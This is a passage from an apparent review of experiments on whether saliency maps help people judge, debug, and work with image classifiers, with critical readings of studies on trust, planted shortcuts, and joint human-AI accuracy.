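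Trust and satisfaction with the explanations did not differ significantly between the three methods. The confidence intervals leave room for differences of up to about 0.4 points on the five-point trust scales. A company choosing between the methods by users' trust alone would have had no reason to prefer any of them.

Grad-CAM users estimated the classifier's accuracy best. Their estimates were 2.2 percentage points closer to the truth than those of Guided Backpropagation users (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.2) and 3.2 points closer than those of LIME users (1.3 to 5.1). Their error rate on single photographs was about 3 percentage points lower than that of LIME users, but the 2-point difference from Guided Backpropagation users was not significant. These advantages are small, and differences in how the maps were displayed may explain part of them. Grad-CAM's colours lay over a clearly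 visible photograph, whereas the photograph behind LIME's map was faint and Guided Backpropagation's map had none behind it. Kares and colleagues reduced this problem by placing the original photograph above every map.

It is also unclear whether any of the maps helped, because every group saw maps. ResNet-50 labels about three quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly. If the six test photographs were typical, a participant who always answered "correct" would have been wrong about 25% of the time, compared with 37% to 40% for the groups.

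Guided Backpropagation scored best on four of the seven metrics. Two of the four measure faithfulness: deletion, and monotonicity, which is whether the class probability rises in step with the map's scores as pixels return to the image. The other two measure how concise the map is and how much of the highlight falls inside the box around the object. Kares and colleagues suggest that Guided Backpropagation may therefore suit audits and safety-critical uses, where faithfulness matters most, although they call the evidence inconclusive. Using it this way is risky because Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps hardly change when the network's weights are random, so an auditor could approve a broken network whose map looks nearly the same as a working one's.

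Kares and colleagues then tested within each method whether people estimated accuracy better for classes whose maps had better scores. Of 21 combinations of metric and method, 12 gave a significant result, and in 7 of those, better scores went with worse estimates. The table lists these seven. A positive number is the increase in people's estimation error, in percentage points, that went with a one-unit rise in the metric.

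| Metric | Better value | Method | Change in error per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Higher | LIME | +9.54 |
| Monotonicity | Higher | Guided Backpropagation | +32.37 |
| Sparseness | Lower | Guided Backpropagation | −46.33 |
| Sparseness | Lower | LIME | −13.33 |
| Entropy complexity | Lower | Grad-CAM | −15.26 |
| Average sensitivity to small changes in the image | Lower | Grad-CAM | −305.60 |
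| Average sensitivity to small changes in the image | Lower | LIME | −95.04 |

For LIME, an insertion score that was better by 0.1 went with estimates that were about 1 percentage point worse. The large number for Grad-CAM's sensitivity reflects the metric's scale and does not mean that the effect was huge. (One sentence in the paper attributes the wrong-way result for entropy complexity to Guided Backpropagation, but the table of results and the discussion both give Grad-CAM.)

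Deletion scores were related to users' performance in the expected direction for Guided Backpropagation and LIME, as was overlap with the object's bounding box for Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation. Kares and colleagues consider these two metrics the best candidates for roughly predicting how well users will do, but they conclude that none of the seven metrics can replace a user study.

These associations are weaker evidence than their statistical significance suggests. There were only 12 classes, so each method had only 12 values of each metric. The statistical model allowed for differences between people but not between classes, so it treated dozens of answers about the same three maps as separate evidence on the metric. Some classes may have been easier to judge for reasons unrelated to their maps. The sparseness results are also doubtful because sparseness and entropy complexity rank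 the three methods in exactly opposite orders, although lower values of both are supposed to mean a more concise map. The researchers may have read the sparseness scale backwards, in which case its two results were in the expected direction.

### Whether the metrics or faithfulness itself is at fault

Colin and colleagues compared each method's utility with its deletion score on all three tasks. They found no clear relation, or perhaps a weak negative one, since some of the least useful methods on the wolves and leaves tasks had among the best deletion scores. Insertion and a third metric, μFidelity, predicted utility no better. Colin and colleagues conclude that the metrics may no longer be suited to guiding the field, and that concentrating too heavily on faithfulness seems to make explanations less useful.

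The evidence is much stronger for the first conclusion than for the second. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues use deletion and insertion scores but treat them as imperfect, and Picard and colleagues showed that changing the fill can change how deletion ranks the methods. If a metric can rank methods wrongly for faithfulness, its failure to predict usefulness is weak evidence about whether faithfulness is useful.

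The results of Kares and colleagues point to the same problem. Among LIME's maps, people's estimates tended to be better when the deletion score was better, but worse when the insertion score was better. If both metrics measured faithfulness, more faithful maps would have both helped and hindered the same people on the same task.

Colin and colleagues' control maps provide some evidence that faithfulness matters. These maps used no information from the model, so they could match its reasoning only by luck, and they scored 0.95 on wolves, where Grad-CAM scored 1.34. The comparison is crude because the two kinds of map also looked different. Studies that compare attribution methods generally have this weakness. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that the methods vary in visual appearance and complexity as well as in faithfulness, and any of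 these might explain why people do better with one than another.

Baer and colleagues therefore varied faithfulness alone. They used line graphs because people looking at photographs can use what they already know about the objects. Each graph was a randomly wandering line with one added feature, a peak for class A or a valley for class B. A simulated AI labelled the graph by this feature, so the researchers knew exactly what a correct map should highlight. The wandering line had its own peaks and valleys of about the same size, so the added feature was hard to find without help.

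The 200 participants were in groups that saw highlights overlapping the true feature by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Baer and colleagues lowered the overlap by shifting the highlight sideways without changing its appearance. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback and then predicted the AI's labels for 20 more. The highlights stayed visible during the test but could not reveal the label, because they marked a place on the line without showing whether a peak or a valley there was the feature.

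| Overlap with the true feature | Correct predictions | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, so less faithful highlights made the AI harder to predict. The drop in accuracy between 100% and 85% overlap was too uncertain to interpret, since the true difference could be anything from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Accuracy did not differ meaningfully between 70% and 55% overlap, and nobody in those two groups predicted more than 75% of the labels.

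Because of this unevenness, a comparison of attribution methods could find no correlation between faithfulness and usefulness, even with a perfect faithfulness metric. If one method resembled the 70% highlights and another the 55% highlights, the metric would rank them correctly, but people would do about equally badly with both, even though a large enough improvement in faithfulness would help them.

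The experiment used no real network or photographs, and it tested only one way for a map to be wrong. Real maps might highlight a wrong region along with the right one, or vary in quality from image to image. The experiment is still the most direct evidence on the question, and it strongly suggests that faithfulness matters to people who need to predict what a model will do.

It also supports Colin and colleagues' view that faithfulness is not enough. Even with perfect highlights, many participants stayed near 50%, and only 14 of 51 could name the pattern that the AI used. The random line sometimes masked the feature, so even someone who knew the rule might have scored below 100%. The highlight showed people where to look, but they had to work out for themselves that the difference between a peak and a valley mattered. People had a similar problem with the fox maps. A better faithfulness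 metric would help researchers reject misleading maps, but it would not measure whether people understood the accurate ones.

Participants' own ratings were also an unreliable guide to whether they could predict the AI. They rated how well they understood it and how satisfactory the explanations were, but these ratings correlated with how well they predicted the AI in only one of the four groups, the one with perfect highlights.

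## Case reports and experiments on finding model faults

A saliency map can help someone find a fault in a model even if it doesn't help them predict the model's outputs. The map only needs to hint that a classifier relies on snow, for example, because a developer can then test this by changing the photographs or the training set. The best-known arguments for saliency maps are based on cases in which such a hint helped someone find a real fault.

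### Three faults found with maps

Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell photographs of doctors from photographs of nurses. Its Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hair, which suggested that the network relied on gender. In the training photographs, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers rebalanced the training set, test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%.

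The retraining is better evidence of the fault than the maps are. A highlighted face doesn't show whether the network used gender, age or a pair of glasses, so the researchers had to guess which and then check. It is also unclear how much the maps contributed, because counting the men and women in the training set would have raised the same suspicion.

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a faulty classifier of wolves and huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf and no husky stood in snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the classifier misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

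That is a large change, but some of it may come from thinking about the same ten pictures again, because every student answered twice and no group answered the second time without seeing explanations. The students also saw no explanations of a reliable classifier, so they might have rejected that one too. Colin and colleagues' experiment on wolves and huskies is stronger evidence because it included a group that saw no maps.

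In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a fault that nobody had planted. Their classifier was good at recognising horses in PASCAL photographs, but for some photographs the saliency maps highlighted a source tag in the corner, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. Removing the tag stopped the classifier from recognising the horse, and pasting the tag onto a photograph of a car made the classifier label it a horse. This is the most convincing of the three cases because the shortcut was previously unknown and editing the pictures confirmed that the classifier relied on it.

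These cases don't show how often developers who inspect maps miss a fault or suspect one that is absent. Researchers publish maps that exposed a shortcut, but they have nothing to publish when a map looks fine and the fault stays hidden. Suppose 10 of 100 classifiers rely on a shortcut, and a developer inspects maps for all 100. The developer suspects 8 of the faulty classifiers and 27 of the sound ones. Each of the 8 would make a good case report, but only 8 of the 35 suspicions (23%) are correct, and the developer misses two faulty classifiers. To measure both kinds of error, researchers have to plant faults in some models and leave others alone.

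### Dog classifiers for sale

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) sorts faults by where they arise. The training data can contain a shortcut or wrong labels, a programming error can reset some of the network's weights, and users can give the network images unlike those it was trained on.

The researchers first tested maps without human judges. To teach a network a shortcut, they pasted every bird in the training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network classified 97% of empty skies and forests as if the animals were there. The researchers then compared maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that marked only the background. Thirteen methods had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.44 to 0.70 with the ideal. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which did best in the ROAR experiment, scored below 0.1. All 15 scored at least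 0.78 against a second ideal map, but that map was partly based on each method's own map of the bare background.

Maps were less useful for finding wrong labels. The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels and compared maps of the same photograph from two networks, one trained with the photograph's correct label and the other with its wrong label. The similarity between the maps was 0.73 to 0.99. Such maps may still be faithful, because a network that has learned to label a particular bird as a dog may well do so using the pixels that show the bird.

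In the experiment with people, 54 participants played quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Most had some experience of machine learning. They saw photographs with the predicted breeds and with maps from plain gradients, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether the classifier was ready for sale. Besides a sound classifier, there were four faulty conditions:

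- In the shortcut condition, each breed had its own background in the training photographs, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees.
- In the random-label condition, the network had learned from shuffled labels.
- In the reset condition, the network's top layer had random weights.
- In the unfamiliar-breed condition, a sound network classified breeds it had never seen.

Participants clearly rejected the classifier in the random-label, reset and unfamiliar-breed conditions, mainly because of the predicted labels and rarely because of the maps. Someone who sees a beagle labelled "pug" doesn't need a map to know that something is wrong. These conditions therefore provide little evidence about whether people can use maps when the labels don't reveal the fault.

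The shortcut condition is a better test because its test photographs had the same matching backgrounds as the training set, so the labels would have revealed little about the model's fault. The table shows the average ratings.

| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Shortcut | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, people rated the shortcut classifier more than 1.5 points below the sound one, but with Integrated Gradients maps they rated it slightly higher. For all three methods, most participants said the shortcut classifier's maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected. They were judging plausibility, which is enough to expose an obvious shortcut such as relying on the scenery.

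Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants failed to identify faulty models from the maps, because ratings of the shortcut classifier varied widely and some people still recommended it. The average ratings for gradients and SmoothGrad are more encouraging. However, the study doesn't describe a group without maps, so part of the drop in ratings may have come from the photographs, which showed dogs in front of waterfalls and highways.

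### Shortcuts the user does not know about

An engineer who suspects that a network relies on a hospital's tag can look at the maps for X-rays that carry the tag, but one who doesn't suspect this may only inspect X-rays without it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) compared these two situations in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used networks that estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, or name dog breeds. Each faulty network associated one class with a planted signal, either a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

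To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the class $j$ that went with the signal:

$$\text{score} = P\left(f(x_{\text{signal}}) = j \mid f(x) \neq j\right)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the predicted class for an image $x$, and $x_{\text{signal}}$ is the same image with the signal added. They called a network faulty if the score was above 0.85, and sound if the score was below 0.1 for every class and signal.

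They then compared the maps using SSIM. As a rule of thumb, they took 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table shows the bone age results for two of the four methods they tested. The ideal map marks only the signal.

| Maps compared | Tag, gradient | Tag, Guided Backpropagation | Blur, gradient | Blur, Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on images with the signal, and the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
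| Sound network on images with the signal, and the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.61 | not given | not given |
| Faulty and sound networks on images with the signal | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Faulty and sound networks on images without the signal | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |

To a user who knows what to look for, the maps reveal a visible tag but not a blurred background. No method scored above 0.35 on the blur in any of the three tasks.

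The second row concerns false alarms. Gradient maps of a network that ignored the tag resembled the tag-only map almost as closely (0.56) as maps of a network that relied on it (0.65). On dog breeds, maps of the network that ignored the tag resembled the tag-only map more closely (0.76) than maps of the network that relied on it (0.71). A developer who saw the tag highlighted could easily discard a sound model. One possible reason is that letters have sharp edges, which several methods tend to highlight regardless of what the network has learned. The tag-only map is also blank almost everywhere, so any map with large blank areas will resemble it somewhat.

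The last row represents a user who doesn't know about the signal. If the faulty and sound networks have similar maps for ordinary images, the user can't tell from them that anything is wrong. Guided Backpropagation's maps were similar, as one would expect from the randomisation tests. The gradient maps did differ, with a similarity of only 0.37. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that none of the methods reveals an unknown tag. They may be right, since a user has only one network and can't compare it with another, but the similarity figure alone doesn't establish this. Two sound networks with different starting weights might have maps that differ just as much.

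### A classifier that reads the maps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object to these measures. They invented a perfect explanation method, which marked the shortcut for faulty networks, and a useless one, which produced random noise. On images without the shortcut, the similarity between maps for faulty and sound networks was 0.991 with the perfect method and 0.996 with the noise, so the measure barely distinguished the two methods. But the comparison may be unfair. Adebayo and colleagues found an SSIM below 0.001 for two images of random noise, so the two teams probably scaled their maps differently.

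Cardozo and colleagues trained a classifier to decide from a single explanation whether a network was faulty or sound. For each kind of shortcut, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks to name simple shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 faulty and 70 sound networks, then tested it on explanations from the other 60, using new images. The classifier's test accuracy is called the Explainer Divergence Score, and guessing would score 50%.

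The idea comes from information theory. For a very good classifier, the average error $\ell$, measured in bits, is approximately

$$\ell \approx 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if explanations of faulty and sound networks are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers were rarely good enough for this formula to hold, so the researchers reported accuracy instead.

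The table shows the results for Integrated Gradients maps. The "unrelated images" did not contain the shortcut and belonged to a class not associated with it.

| Planted shortcut | Flat shapes, all images | Flat shapes, unrelated images | 3D scenes, all images | 3D scenes, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
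| Noise over the whole image | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

The maps therefore contained information about the fault even when the shortcut was absent, but Cardozo and colleagues found no obvious sign of the fault that a person could use. They conclude that explanations may be able to reveal unknown shortcuts if researchers develop tools to extract this information.

The result is weaker evidence for failure-finding than the percentages suggest, because the classifier had learned from 140 networks with known answers, all either sound or affected by the same kind of shortcut. A developer with one network and no idea what might be wrong has no such set of examples. The classifier may also have picked up a side effect of training on altered images, in which case it could flag a network without indicating what to repair. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations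 for Explanation Evaluation*, also train programs on the information that people in a study would see. They warn against using a program's accuracy to predict human accuracy, although in their experiments, when the programs' accuracy differed greatly between explanations, people's accuracy did too.

The two papers are compatible, because a map can contain information about a fault in a form that people cannot read.

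### What people did with and without a warning

The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues also had a group without explanations, which their earlier study lacked. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Only some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. Besides SmoothGrad, the study tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user chose, and influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. The table shows median ratings on the same five-point scale.

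| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, SmoothGrad maps lowered the median rating for the faulty classifier from 4 to 3, a statistically significant drop, and left the median for the sound one at 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so the typical participant was undecided about a classifier that should not have gone into use. A warning did not help participants who had SmoothGrad maps. Only those who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty classifier, and TCAV requires someone to name the concept to be tested.

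Romy Müller's review, *How explainable AI affects human performance*, counts both of these studies as showing benefits because maps made people less likely to recommend a biased model and more likely to recommend a sound one. The studies' own authors are pessimistic. Müller looks at whether people did better with maps, so a fall from 4 to 3 counts as a benefit. Adebayo and colleagues look at whether people would have stopped the faulty model, and by that standard a 3 is a failure.

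The 2022 study gives Müller's count some support, because unwarned people with SmoothGrad maps distinguished between the two classifiers and people without explanations did not. The 2020 study is harder to count as evidence of a benefit, because it compared methods and classifiers with each other and so cannot show that people did better with maps than without them. Müller also credits the 2022 paper with finding that maps helped with shortcuts and not with the other faults, but it was the 2020 study that tested those other faults.

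### A bias that has no place in the picture

In *Do explanations expose bias?*, Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025) tested a fault that, unlike a tag or a background, has no location in the image. They trained a fair face-recognition model on balanced synthetic faces, and two biased models on data in which either the light-skinned or the dark-skinned faces appeared only from the front. Forty people made 32 comparisons each, using layer-wise relevance propagation maps to choose between models.

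People chose the fair model over the model trained with only frontal dark-skinned faces 52.8% of the time, which is close to guessing (p = 0.36). They chose the biased model trained with only frontal light-skinned faces over the fair model 58.1% of the time (p = 0.005). Their confidence did not reliably follow which model was fair.

The evidence that the maps failed to expose the bias is stronger than the evidence that they misled people. The p-values come from a binomial test, which assumes that every choice is independent, but each person made many choices. If a few participants consistently preferred the look of one model's maps, the second p-value is too small. The maps failed to expose the bias because it came from a gap in the training data, and a map of one face can't show which other faces were missing from that data. A developer would find this bias sooner by measuring accuracy separately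 for each skin tone and pose.

### Repairing the map without repairing the model

A developer who finds a shortcut may try to remove it by training the model with a penalty for maps that highlight the wrong region. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested whether this changes the model or only its maps. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and planted three kinds of shortcut: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a tint over the whole picture. They varied the shortcut's strength by including the matching cue in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images.

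Some of their training methods minimise the network's labelling errors plus a penalty on the map, weighted by $\lambda$, as Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim's training on blurred photographs does. Invariance penalises highlights outside the object, and Alignment penalises differences between the map and the object's outline. Other methods change the training images instead. The most successful of these, Sufficiency, also trains the network on the object with everything else removed.

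The researchers measured the network's behaviour in two ways. They tested its accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer went with the label, and they compared its accuracy on the object alone with its accuracy on the shortcut alone:

$$\Phi = A_{\text{object}} - A_{\text{shortcut}}$$

A positive value means the network does better with the object than with the shortcut. Each map's plausibility score is the share of its highlight that fell on the object, and a removal test measured its faithfulness. The table summarises the results for ResNet18, a convolutional network.

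| Measure | Invariance and Alignment | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain in accuracy without the shortcut | At most 1.6 percentage points | Up to 4.8 points |
| Reliance on the object | Small and inconsistent gains | Clear gains for squares and strongly matched backgrounds |
| Plausibility | Average gain of up to 14 points | Modest gains |
| Faithfulness | Better for some gradient-based maps | Often worse |

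The methods that made maps look best did little to change what the network relied on. The method with the largest effect on the network often made its maps less faithful. Sufficiency worked best on squares and backgrounds because it could remove them without damaging the object. Removing the background doesn't eliminate a tint, because the tint also covers the object.

When the coloured square matched the label in 95% of the training images, combining all the training methods raised accuracy, made the network rely less on the square and moved the highlights onto the object. Yet the maps became less faithful for every attribution method tested. The original network's maps had been faithful because they marked the square, which the network relied on. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training shifted the highlights towards the object more than it shifted what the network relied on. A developer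 who checked this repair by looking at the maps would overestimate how well it had worked.

The accuracy gains are probably overstated, because the researchers chose $\lambda$ using the same test on which they reported the gains. The faithfulness scores depend on what replaces removed pixels, although two kinds of replacement led to similar conclusions. The pictures were also small and artificial. However, the central finding doesn't depend on exact sizes, only on there being cases in which one measure improves while another gets worse, and the experiments produced many of them.

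### How developers use maps

Most of these experiments gave people a fixed set of maps and asked for a judgment, but professional developers can choose their own images and follow up on a suspicion. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) interviewed developers about this in *How Can Explainability Methods Be Used to Support Bug Identification in Computer Vision Models?*, as did Sun, Gao and colleagues (2023) in *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop Between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks Through Local Explanations*.

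According to Müller's review, developers in these studies found maps useful for forming and testing ideas about which features a model uses, noticing highlights in unreasonable places, and working out why a model is not robust. Maps were most useful for understanding wrong predictions, but they could also reveal faults behind correct ones. In a realistic search for faults, people with more AI experience relied more on maps.

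This fits the successful case reports, in which a map prompted researchers to run a further test. Selvaraju and colleagues changed the training set, and Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the photographs. The participants who had to rate a dog classifier couldn't run further tests, so their undecided ratings may underestimate what a developer can do with the same maps. But interviews about what developers find useful can't show how many faults those developers missed.

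In the interviews, Balayn and colleagues also found that developers sometimes settled on an apparent problem after a few examples and stopped looking for others. They also tended to assume that the features highlighted for correct predictions were relevant and those highlighted for wrong predictions were not. This would be a serious mistake with the snow classifier, because it uses snow to reach its right answers as well as its wrong ones.

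The developers in Sun and colleagues' study found working with maps laborious. They couldn't tell from a handful of maps whether a problem affected the whole dataset, and even when they confirmed a problem, they did not always know what to do next. For example, a developer who finds snow highlighted in five photographs of wolves still has to find out how many of the wolves in the training set stand in snow, and then collect pictures of wolves that don't.

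## Experiments in which people and models classify images together

A developer can run further tests when a saliency map looks suspicious, but an everyday user of a model mostly needs to label the next image correctly. Several experiments have therefore measured joint accuracy, which is how often people make the correct final decision with a model's help.

### Which comparison isolates the map

To interpret joint accuracy, researchers need to compare it with the accuracy of the person alone, of the model alone, and of a person who sees the model's prediction without a map. Only the last comparison isolates the map's effect, because a prediction can change people's answers by itself. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms without maps but with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion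 was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

Maps can also change how often people agree with a model without making them better at spotting its mistakes. Suppose the ranger sorts 100 photographs, either accepting the classifier's label or choosing the other animal. Without maps, the ranger accepts 70% of the right labels and 40% of the wrong ones. Convincing maps raise both figures by 10 points, to 80% and 50%. The table shows how many photographs the ranger labels correctly when the classifier is right 50% of the time and when it is right 80% of the time.

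| Who decides | Classifier right on 50 | Classifier right on 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranger alone | 60 | 60 |
| Classifier alone | 50 | 80 |
| Ranger who sees the labels | 65 | 68 |
| Ranger who sees the labels and maps | 65 | 74 |

With the weaker classifier, the ranger accepts five more right labels and five more wrong ones, so the maps change nothing overall. In general, if $q$ is the share of labels that are right, and maps raise acceptance of right labels by $\Delta_R$ and of wrong labels by $\Delta_W$, joint accuracy changes by

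$$q\,\Delta_R - (1-q)\,\Delta_W$$

With the better classifier, this is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points. The maps seem to help only because the ranger agrees more often with a classifier that is usually right, and accepting every label would have been even better.

### Accepting or rejecting a classifier's label

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, ran such an experiment with 320 people recruited online. Of these, 161 saw ImageNet photographs and 159 saw photographs of 120 dog breeds. Each person saw 30 test photographs, each with ResNet-34's label and confidence score, and decided whether the label was right. Everyone also read a definition of the predicted class and saw three typical photographs of it.

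For each collection, one group got no further help. Two groups saw saliency maps, one from Grad-CAM and the other from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small area of the image that keeps the class score as high as possible. A fourth group saw the output of a program that highlights the most prominent object without using the classifier. The last group saw the three training photographs of the predicted class most similar to the test photograph, judged by the network's internal activations. Each group had 30 to 35 people.

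A third of the photographs had correct labels, a third had incorrect labels, and a third were adversarial, meaning that the researchers had altered them slightly to make the network misclassify them. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

| Extra help | ImageNet, all | ImageNet, natural only | Dogs, all | Dogs, natural only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 73.2 | 61.7 | 58.3 |
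| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 73.9 | 60.6 | 58.5 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 73.4 | 56.7 | 55.7 |
| Prominent object | 72.1 | 72.3 | 61.7 | 58.9 |
| Similar training photographs | 76.1 | 76.6 | 57.2 | 56.7 |

On ImageNet, similar photographs helped significantly more than Grad-CAM or the prominent-object maps. The three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly, even though the prominent-object maps ignored the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate why similar photographs can work better with a bee-eater that the network had labelled "lorikeet". The photographs of real lorikeets showed a blue and orange pattern that the bird lacked. Heatmaps often marked the main object whether the label was right or wrong.

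The results for natural dog photographs closely match the ranger's first case. With Grad-CAM, people accepted 77.9% of the right labels, up from 75.1%, and 60.5% of the wrong ones, up from 58.3%, so the two changes nearly cancelled out. Extremal Perturbation raised acceptance of wrong labels by 9 points and of right labels by only 4.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that attribution maps hurt performance on dogs. This is well supported for Extremal Perturbation, whose users did significantly worse than people without extra help. People who saw similar photographs also did significantly worse. Grad-CAM users scored about one point lower than people without extra help, but the difference was not significant and came from the adversarial photographs. The overall figures imply that people spotted roughly 68% of the wrong labels on the adversarial photographs without extra help, 65% with Grad-CAM,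 and 58% to 59% with Extremal Perturbation or similar photographs. The researchers explain that a heatmap often covers a large part of the dog without showing which feature matters, and that the similar photographs often showed a breed hard to tell from the real one. Every group found dogs hard and scored below the 67% that someone would have got by rejecting every label, since two thirds of the labels were wrong.

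Most of the network's labels are right outside the experiment, so Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the results for natural photographs to match the original collections. They compared people with a simple rule that accepts a label whenever the network's confidence is above a threshold. On ImageNet, the rule was right 80.8% of the time, people who saw only the label and confidence score 84.8%, and the best heatmap group 88.8%. Much of the apparent benefit from heatmaps resembles the ranger's gain with the better classifier. Grad-CAM had raised acceptance of right ImageNet labels by 3.5 points and of wrong ones by 1.4, and the reweighting makes right labels count for more. Even people shown the prominent-object maps beat the rule by about 6 points.

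On dogs, the rule scored 81.1%, higher than every group except the one shown similar photographs (82.9%). People without maps also did worse than the rule, so the comparison mainly shows that amateurs are bad at overruling a network on dog breeds, although the paper's abstract presents the result as harm done by maps.

The paper also tests whether localisation scores predict joint accuracy on individual photographs. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.15 to 0.22 for three scores, including the pointing game. In the other cases it was between −0.12 and 0.07. These low correlations are weaker evidence against the scores than they appear, because only about two people judged each photograph with each method, so the accuracy for a single photograph is very noisy. The test also used only correctly labelled photographs, so it cannot show whether a high localisation score helps people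 reject a wrong label.

A small follow-up tested 11 researchers in machine learning and computer vision. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, and the six who used similar photographs were right 76.7% of the time. Knowing how saliency maps work did not obviously make the maps more useful, but every researcher had some explanation, so there was no baseline without one.

### Guessing ages with real and faulty maps

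Nguyen and colleagues did not show participants any maps designed to misrepresent the classifier. Chu and colleagues included such maps in a trial in which people guessed ages, and found that the faulty maps did not significantly reduce trust. They also measured how far people's guesses were from the true ages.

| Who guessed | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 10.0 |
| Model alone | 8.5 |
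| Person who saw the model's estimate | 8.4 |
| The same, with the model's own map | 8.0 |
| The same, with the map of a model trained on misleading backgrounds | 8.5 |
| The same, with random blobs | 8.7 |
| Person who saw an estimate from "Pat", an AI with a name and a picture | 8.0 |
| Person who saw the range of the model's top three estimates | 8.0 |

The model's estimate helped, but adding a map made no significant difference. Among the map conditions, errors were smallest with the real maps and largest with the random blobs, as one would expect if faithful maps helped a little. Chu and colleagues designed the trial to detect differences of about a year, so it could easily have missed a benefit of a few months. Even if the real maps did help, giving the model a name and a face worked just as well.

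The model's estimates made people's guesses worse where the model was far off and people tended to be close. Of the three most successful displays (the real map, Pat and the range), only the range did not make guesses significantly worse in these cases. A wide range shows directly that the model is unsure, while a map of the eyes and mouth looks much the same whether the estimate is good or bad.

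Another group saw no estimates, but beforehand they studied a collection of maps and read a summary explaining that the model relied most on the area around the eyes and on lines in the face. Their guesses improved by 1.2 years, compared with 1.8 years for people who saw the estimates. Maps of individual faces without estimates had almost no effect. The summary may have worked simply because it was good advice about judging age, but the result suggests that people can use a general rule more easily than a separate map for each picture.

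### Doctors reading eye photographs and chest X-rays

Doctors know more about their images than amateurs know about dog breeds, so they might get more from a map. In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019) had ten ophthalmologists grade 1,796 retinal photographs for damage caused by diabetes. The doctors graded unaided, with the model's predicted grades, or with both the predicted grades and a heatmap. In the table, sensitivity is the share of patients with at least moderate disease that the doctors identified, and specificity is the share of other patients that they correctly cleared.

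| Help | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 96.6% |
| Grades | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Grades and heatmap | 88.7% | 95.5% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the grades. Adding the heatmap raised sensitivity by 1.2 points and lowered specificity by 0.6 points, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. If these differences are real, adding heatmaps would lead to about one more detected case and about five more false alarms among 1,000 patients of whom 100 have the disease.

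When the doctors had both grades and heatmaps, they chose among the five grades more accurately for patients with the disease and less accurately for patients without it (P = 0.006). The errors on healthy patients were overdiagnoses, because a healthy eye belongs in the lowest grade. One possible reason is that a heatmap can draw attention to harmless spots in a healthy eye.

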